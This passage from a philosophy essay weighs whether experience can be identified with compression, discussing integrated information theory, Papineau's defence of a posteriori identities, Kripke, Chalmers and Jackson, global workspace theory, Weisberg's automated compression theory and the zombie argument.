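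These assumptions narrow the choice of postulates, but they are also open to dispute. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, epiphenomenalists believe that experience exists but has no effects. They could accept the axiom that experience exists but reject the corresponding postulate. And IIT's conclusion about the two triangles cannot support the principle that determines how many conscious systems they form.

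### Why would causes feel like anything?

Integrated information theory does not beg the question by starting from experience. Someone who believes that experience belongs to an immaterial soul can accept all five axioms and reject all five postulates, so the axioms do not assume that consciousness is integrated information. Using the axioms as data is legitimate, but it depends on how far people can trust their own descriptions of experience.

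The trouble comes when integrated information theory translates its axioms about experience into postulates about physical systems. According to the axiom of intrinsicality, an experience exists for itself, meaning that somebody feels it. The corresponding postulate requires only that the system make a difference to itself, as a central-heating system does when the boiler warms the thermostat that switches off the boiler. The postulate leaves out the feeling, and the theory brings it back through its explanatory identity, which equates an experience with a structure of causes. The axioms give no reason to accept that identity to someone who doubts that a structure of causes feels like anything.

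Even if all five translations were right, they would show only that every conscious system meets the postulates. For all they show, unconscious systems could meet them too, just as cats have the heart, lungs and spine that every dog has. Tononi and Boly believe that their list of axioms is complete, so that no other property belongs to every experience, but even a complete list would not rule that out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory could have claimed only that conscious systems must meet the postulates, and suggests that IIT's proponents go further for the sake of simplicity.

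Tononi and Boly report that listeners often ask why a cause-effect structure would give rise to experience. They answer that the question wrongly puts the physical first, since the structure is the experience and does not produce it. This answer corrects a misunderstanding of the theory but gives a doubter no reason to believe the theory, and it would beg the question if they offered it as one.

Their reply to the unfolding argument has the same weakness. They object, with some justice, that the argument's supporters assume consciousness is a matter of what a system does. They then say that if we define consciousness by what it is, only a suitable internal organisation can account for it. But a functionalist can agree that pain is whatever feels a certain way and still believe that the feeling depends on what the system does.

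The identity has a better defence if it explains details of experience that other theories leave out. Tononi and Boly's best example is space. They extend Tononi's argument about the blank wall by claiming that only a densely connected grid could specify the relations between places, and that much of the back of the cortex consists of such grids. Interfering with these areas can change or abolish the experience of space. Any theory on which the brain maps the visual field would predict that, but IIT also offers an explanation for an exception. Some circuits below the cortex contain maps that help to direct the eyes but seem to contribute nothing to experience. IIT's explanation is that their units lack sideways connections. A theory about loops might explain this too, since sideways connections can form loops.

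To justify its postulates over rival ones, IIT needs a case in people where its predictions differ. It implies that neurons contribute to an experience even when they are silent, because the structure of the experience depends on what they could do. Disabling silent neurons with a drug should therefore change the experience even if no neuron's activity changes. But what people say and remember depends on neural activity, so if the disabled neurons would have stayed silent anyway, the person would report the same experience with or without the drug. Asking people what they experienced therefore couldn't confirm this prediction, which sets IIT apart from most other theories.

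## Can the identity be defended without assuming it?

The Maguires could answer doubters as Tononi and Boly do, by saying that compression is experience rather than something that produces it. On its own, this reply is no reason to believe them. But it draws on the respectable idea that people discover identities by investigation, and that a true identity leaves nothing further to explain.

### Water, H2O and Mark Twain

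Chemists had to discover that water is H2O. Nobody could have learned it by thinking about the meaning of "water", so the identity is a posteriori. Many materialists think that pain is identical to some brain state in the same way, and for them "experience is compression" would be another such discovery.

Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, argues that such an identity would need no explanation. Someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can ask why he had two names, but not why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, because there was only one man and he could not have been anyone else. If experience is compression, asking why compression comes with experience is equally confused.

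People still feel that something is missing, an impression the philosopher Joseph Levine named "the explanatory gap". Papineau thinks it arises because people have not really accepted the identity, as the way they talk suggests. Fire gives rise to smoke, but H2O doesn't give rise to water, because it is water. Anyone who says that brain processes "give rise to" experience is treating the two as separate things. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, quote a passage in which Chalmers uses this phrase to state the hard problem.

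This defence suits the Maguires' 2010 theory but not Schmidhuber's claim that consciousness is a by-product of compression. A by-product is separate from the process that produces it, so we can still ask how compression produces consciousness. To use this defence, Schmidhuber would have to say instead that being conscious simply is having an active self-symbol.

An identity can also explain other facts. Suppose pain is the state of having some inner condition that injury causes and that leads to avoidance. This would explain why different kinds of nerve activity amount to pain in people and in octopuses. Similarly, if experience is compression, that explains how neurons and toilet rolls could both support it.

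But Papineau thinks we need evidence for identities, and he describes several kinds. Two things may always occur together, or they may behave alike, as water and H2O both expand on freezing. There is also a general argument from causes. A toothache makes people walk to the dentist. If every physical movement has a sufficient physical cause, then the toothache must be something physical, or it would make no difference to the walk.

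The argument from causes supports an identity between experience and some state of the brain, but it favours compression no more than it favours any other process. The other kinds of evidence could favour compression in particular, but so far they don't. Brain recordings do not measure how much a brain compresses, and file compressors appear to compress without feeling anything. Papineau's defence would protect the compression conjecture if we already had good evidence for it.

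### Kripke on heat and pain

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that pain is not like water or heat, and Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) sets out the difference. "Heat is the motion of molecules" and "pain is the firing of C-fibres" both seem as if they could have been false. (C-fibres are nerve fibres that philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever brain process turns out to matter.) But nothing can fail to be itself, so if these identities are true, they could not have been false. Anyone who accepts them has to explain why they seem as if they could have been.

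The claim that heat is moving molecules is easy to defend. People who think they are imagining heat without moving molecules are really imagining something else that feels like heat, such as a strange ray that makes skin feel warm. This defense doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. It fails for the compression conjecture for the same reason. Someone who imagines a brain that compresses like ours but feels no pain can't really be imagining a brain that is in pain without feeling it.

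Kripke's argument needs a further step because, as Levine points out in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, our inability to rule something out does not make it possible. Kripke seems to think that a sufficiently clear idea shows how things could really be. A compressionist can reject this, but it would help to explain in another way why the identity seems as if it could be false.

Papineau defends the identity by describing a mistake he calls the antipathetic fallacy. When we think "the experience of seeing red is such-and-such activity in the visual cortex", the words before "is" tend to make us imagine something red, while the words after it do not. The description of brain activity therefore seems to leave out the experience, although it may refer to that very experience without making us imagine it. Papineau has compared thinking about an experience to filling a blank with a sample of it,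 as a quotation contains the words it mentions.

The philosopher Pär Sundström objects that "the experience of seeing red is John's most salient current experience" has the same lopsided form, yet nobody finds it hard to believe. Papineau replies that we may also quietly imagine red when we think of John's experience. That is possible, but he admits the question needs experiments.

Papineau also argues that our intuitions don't count against materialism, even if nobody can explain them. Many dualists accept that every physical event has a physical cause. On that view a non-physical experience can't affect what anybody says, so people would insist that experience is non-physical whether or not it was. This is a good argument against those dualists, but it has no force against someone who thinks experience moves the body, or that we know our own experience directly and not through its effects.

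### Can we work out the identity from the physical facts?

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, describe another difference between water and experience. They argue that someone who understood the word "water" and had a complete description of the world could work out by reasoning alone that water is H2O. The description would include where H2O is found, how it behaves and what it looks like to people, so that person could tell that H2O was the stuff they had been calling "water".

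Chalmers and Jackson think we can apply "water" to a detailed description without a definition of water, just as we can judge whether someone knows something without a definition of knowledge. Suppose Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Most people who hear the story judge that Smith's belief is true but isn't knowledge, although four decades of attempts had produced no generally accepted definition of "knowledge" when they wrote.

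Chalmers and Jackson were replying to Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, who had argued in 1999 that truths about water do not follow from physics in this way, and that science explains water perfectly well regardless. Block and Stalnaker imagined a Twin Earth where a different substance, XYZ, fills the lakes. A person who read a complete physics textbook could not deduce that H2O is water, because for all she knew she was living on Twin Earth. Chalmers and Jackson answer that she lacks only the information about where she is, and that she can make the deduction once she has it.

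If Chalmers and Jackson are right, and if explaining experience requires a deduction of this kind, then the compression conjecture has a problem. "Compression" has an exact definition, so a perfect reasoner with a complete description of a brain could work out whether the brain compresses. But our concept of pain doesn't seem to tell us that anything that compresses in a certain way is in pain. (Chalmers and Jackson leave open in this paper whether truths about experience follow from physics. Chalmers argues elsewhere that they don't.)

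Papineau doubts that we can deduce even "water is H2O", but his main reply is that we don't need the deduction. It can't explain the identity, because identities need no explanation, and ordinary evidence can justify believing the identity without it. Once we accept that water is H2O, we can explain why ice floats whether we deduced the identity or discovered it.

Papineau's reply is convincing as far as it goes, but he does not discuss the fact that a deduction would also pick out one candidate. A complete description of the lakes leaves no doubt about which substance is water. But if we had a complete description of a brain, it would include C-fibres firing, data being compressed and information spreading between regions. On Papineau's own view, we could not tell from our concept of pain which of these was the pain, so we would need some other way to choose between them.

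Simplicity can support the identity against dualism. Block and Stalnaker imagine "ghost heat", a non-physical substance that accompanies molecular motion and has all the same effects. No observation rules it out, but we reject it because we don't need it. Similarly, if experience and compression always occurred together, it would be simpler to treat them as one thing than as two. But simplicity is no reason to prefer this identity to rival ones, since "experience is compression" is no simpler than "experience is the broadcasting of information".

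### Compression or broadcasting?

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux defend this rival identity. According to the scoping review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, they hold that what we experience in a conscious state is the availability of information to systems including those for speech, memory and planning. Their theory develops Baars's global workspace theory. Anyone who defends the compression identity by analogy with water has to let Dehaene and Changeux defend theirs the same way.

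Chemists had to choose between rival identities too. John Dalton thought that a particle of water contained one atom of hydrogen and one of oxygen. But splitting water with an electric current produces twice as much hydrogen as oxygen by volume, and equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules. Chemists could measure the gases without assuming that water was either HO or H₂O, so the result could count against Dalton's formula.

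The facts the Maguires list in favour of their conjecture do not distinguish between the two theories. Broadcasting the same information to many systems is also useful to an animal, so it could equally explain why consciousness evolved. A brain with a single workspace would also seem to have a single point of view.

A better test would use cases where a brain either compresses or broadcasts information, but not both. The human eye has roughly a hundred million light-sensitive cells but only about a million optic nerve fibres, so the retina must compress heavily. Few people think that the retina has experiences. The broadcasting theory implies that it doesn't, because the retina's information isn't available to the rest of the brain until it is sent on. Defenders of the compression theory must either accept that the retina is slightly conscious or explain why its compression doesn't count.

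Learning offers another test. Suppose volunteers press a key under whichever light comes on, and the lights secretly repeat a ten-step pattern. Their presses get faster, so their brains are exploiting the pattern, but some insist there was none. The broadcasting theory implies that these volunteers were not conscious of the pattern. The compression conjecture suggests that they were, since their brains had found and used it.

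The test isn't entirely fair, though most people would side with the broadcasting theory about this case. A volunteer can report only information that has reached the systems for speech and memory, so anyone who measures experience by reports will find it only where information is widely available. If the Maguires reply that the volunteers experienced the pattern but couldn't report it, no one could use reports to prove them wrong.

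*Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (2025) treats this sort of difficulty as more serious than the feeling of mystery. Feeling that we understand something is a poor guide to whether the explanation is good. A four-year-old will be puzzled to hear that snowflakes have six sides because of the angle between the hydrogen atoms in water, but a story about elves who like the number six may satisfy her. Many philosophers of science instead judge a theory by whether it lets us predict and control things. But to test a theory of consciousness this way, researchers need a way of checking who is conscious of what, and the rival theories disagree about which checks to trust.

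Compression theories would be better supported if they predicted details of experience that the broadcasting theory leaves open. The broadcasting theory explains which information becomes conscious, but does much less to explain why it feels as it does. A compression theory could, for example, use the way a brain compresses colours to predict which colours will look alike, before anyone asks volunteers to compare them. Such a success would be better evidence for compression than any general argument about identities, though it might show only that compression shapes experience, as Ruffini holds.

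### Why red seems simple

In *Explanatory Optimism about the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, Weisberg (2023) uses compression to explain how we know our own experiences, and does not claim that consciousness is compression. According to his automated compression theory (ACT), we access our experiences through automatic, compressed summaries, which make experience look more mysterious than it is.

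Closer To Truth's *Weisberg’s Explanatory Optimism via Automated Compression Theory* lists four features of experience that Weisberg holds responsible. Experiences seem direct, as if nothing came between us and them. They also seem indescribable, simple, and only contingently connected to the brain, as if the same brain activity could have come with a different feeling or with none. The last feature is the one Kripke thought nobody could explain away.

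Weisberg adopts quality space theory, on which a colour quality consists in its similarities to and differences from other colours. If someone can distinguish 100 colours, those colours form 4,950 pairs, which vary in how similar their two colours are. Red is close to orange, further from yellow and very unlike green. On this theory, the quality of red is its position in the whole arrangement.

When the person looks at a tomato and notices how it looks, the brain delivers one compact package rather than 4,950 comparisons. The person is not aware of the processing that produced the package, so the experience seems direct. The comparisons inside the package are hidden too, so red seems simple, and the person can say little about it except that it is red. Those comparisons also connect red with the rest of the brain's work, so hiding them makes red seem to have no particular connection with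 the brain.

Weisberg supports this with examples from expertise. A strong chess player sees at a glance that a position is dangerous, but may struggle to tell a beginner what makes it so. Fluent readers see whole words and need some effort to notice the letters. In both cases, practice makes something complicated seem simple. Similarly, a chord can sound like a single thing to an untrained listener, while a musician hears three notes.

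These examples are good evidence that compression can make a complex thing seem simple and direct, but weaker evidence that it makes things seem *mysterious*. Nobody thinks the danger in a chess position is something physics can't explain. Weisberg could reply that the player can break the danger down into threats and weak squares, whereas nobody can break red down by looking harder. But a view of a crowded street has many parts that we can describe at length, and we can still ask why seeing it feels like anything. So seeming simple cannot be the whole source of the hard problem.

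### What words leave out

Another use of compression concerns ineffability, the sense that no words can capture an experience. *Now is the time* describes a model by Ji and colleagues that treats ineffability as the loss of information on the way from experience to speech. Some invented numbers illustrate the idea. If a person can see 1,024 shades, seeing one of them provides 10 bits. Working memory then settles into the closest of a smaller number of stable states, as a marble rolls into the nearest hollow. If it has 128 such states for colour, 7 bits remain. If the person then uses one of eight colour words, only 3 bits reach the listener, who cannot tell which of 128 shades the speaker saw.

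*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) bases an account of the hard problem on a similar loss. The optic nerve carries tens of millions of bits per second, while people can consciously report at most a few hundred. The paper suggests that the puzzle comes from people's frustration at how much their words leave out when they want others to understand them.

Loss of information explains why descriptions of experience leave out so much. Descriptions of coastlines also leave out a lot, but a photograph can supply the missing detail, and people do not conclude that coastlines are beyond science. Mary's case, from Frank Jackson's thought experiment, seems different. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. She has lost no information, yet she seems to learn something when she first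 sees red.

Weisberg answers that Mary already has the information in unpacked form and lacks only the ability to reach it automatically in compressed form. The Maguires explain in much the same way why a book about red does not make its reader see red. Both answers account for Mary's surprise without adding anything to physics, but neither explains why reaching the information in compressed form should feel like something.

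The philosopher Craig DeLancey also connects the mystery with information, but in nearly the opposite way. He thinks consciousness is hard to explain because it has high Kolmogorov complexity. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Consciousness as Complex Event* quotes his principle that a theory much simpler than the thing it explains needs extra information. If the theory takes 1,000 bits and the phenomenon a million, at least 999,000 more bits are needed. The reviewer objects that slot machines would then be mysterious as well. The objection is fair, because a long record of a slot machine's results has high Kolmogorov complexity but puzzles nobody. Weisberg's account avoids the objection because it attributes our puzzlement to our inability to see the complexity, rather than to the complexity itself.

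### Does explaining the puzzle remove it?

All these accounts are answers to Chalmers's meta-problem. Even a dualist has to explain why people find consciousness puzzling. When someone says that consciousness is mysterious, their lips move, and muscles and nerves move them. A good answer therefore doesn't prove that nothing is mysterious. Weisberg needs a further argument for that, and gives one in three steps:

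1. There is a plausible explanation of how consciousness appears to us that does not mention any exceptional properties, meaning properties that science cannot account for.
2. If there is such an explanation, then how consciousness appears to us gives us no good reason to believe in exceptional properties.
3. So how consciousness appears to us gives us no good reason to believe in them.

Mirages show why the second step is attractive. A driver who learns that hot air bends light loses the reason to believe there is a pool of water on the road ahead. Closer To Truth says the argument hangs by the "thread" of its first step. Weisberg, who summarised his book in 2025 for a symposium in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, concedes that the details still need work.

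Even if the details work out, a critic can answer that explaining why an experience seems a certain way does not explain the experience itself. A driver who learns that a mirage is not water still sees something shimmering. Likewise, if red only seems simple, there is still something it is like for it to seem so. Weisberg cannot dismiss this objection, because he is what he calls a weak illusionist. He accepts that there is something it is like to see red, and says only that we are wrong about some of its properties. The hard problem requires only that experience exists, even if it is neither simple nor indescribable, and Weisberg agrees that it exists.

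Strong illusionists, such as the philosopher Keith Frankish, avoid this objection by denying that phenomenal consciousness exists. But their view would not help defend the compression conjecture, because if there is no experience, compression can't be identical to it.

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, raises a dilemma for materialists who trace the explanatory gap to some special feature of how we think about experience. The dilemma also applies to Weisberg's theory. If the special feature is automatic compression, a zombie physically identical to a person has it too. The theory then explains why the zombie would *say* that red is simple and indescribable, but not what makes our situation different from the zombie's. If the feature is something the zombie lacks, physical science does not explain it.

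Weisberg could answer that there is no difference to explain, because a being physically identical to us would also have experiences. On his view, zombies seem conceivable only because compression hides the connection between experience and the brain. The strength of the dilemma therefore depends on how seriously we should take zombies.

### Do zombies beg the question?

Chalmers uses zombies to argue against materialism in general. Directed at the compression conjecture, the argument goes as follows:

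1. We can conceive of a being whose brain compresses exactly as ours does but that feels nothing.
2. Whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible.
3. If experience were compression, such a being would be impossible.
4. So experience is not compression.

A compressionist can object that this argument begs the question. If experience is compression, the zombie in the first step, which compresses without experience, would both compress and not compress, which makes no sense. Papineau compares the idea of a zombie to the idea that Cicero might have existed without Tully, when they were the same man. He says anyone who fully believed that pain was a brain state would find zombies just as absurd.

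Whether the charge succeeds depends on what "conceive" means. If it means only that we notice no contradiction when we imagine the being, nearly everyone accepts the first step, but the second is false. A person who knows no chemistry notices no contradiction in water without hydrogen, but such water is impossible. If it means that even a perfect reasoner would find no contradiction, the second step is more plausible, but a compressionist has no reason to accept the first. The only obvious reason to be sure that there is no hidden contradiction is that experience is more than compression, which is the argument's conclusion.

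Chalmers replies to the comparison with water that someone who imagines water without hydrogen is missing some facts, and learning them would end the confusion. The description of a zombie already contains every physical fact, so there seems to be nothing left to learn. This does show that water and zombies differ. But a compressionist can say that we can imagine zombies because of how we think about experience, not because we are missing facts. Papineau and Weisberg each try to explain how this happens.

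The charge also depends on the audience, as it did in the argument about Amy. Someone with no view about compression may think hard about zombies, find that they make sense, and reasonably treat this as some evidence that experience is something more than compression, without assuming that conclusion. Papineau reports that nearly everyone, materialists included, finds zombies possible at first. If he and Weisberg explain this impression correctly, it is weak evidence, because we would have it even if zombies were impossible.

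So the compressionist can fairly reject the zombie argument. But that doesn't show that the compression conjecture is true. Nor can the compressionist argue for it by saying that zombies are impossible, because the only ground for calling them impossible is the identity in dispute. Weisberg thinks that his theory, ACT, shifts the burden of proof to those who say that science cannot explain consciousness. That helps materialists in general, because he says ACT can be added to any physicalist theory. A defender of global broadcasting could adopt it unchanged and give the same answer to the zombie argument as the Maguires.
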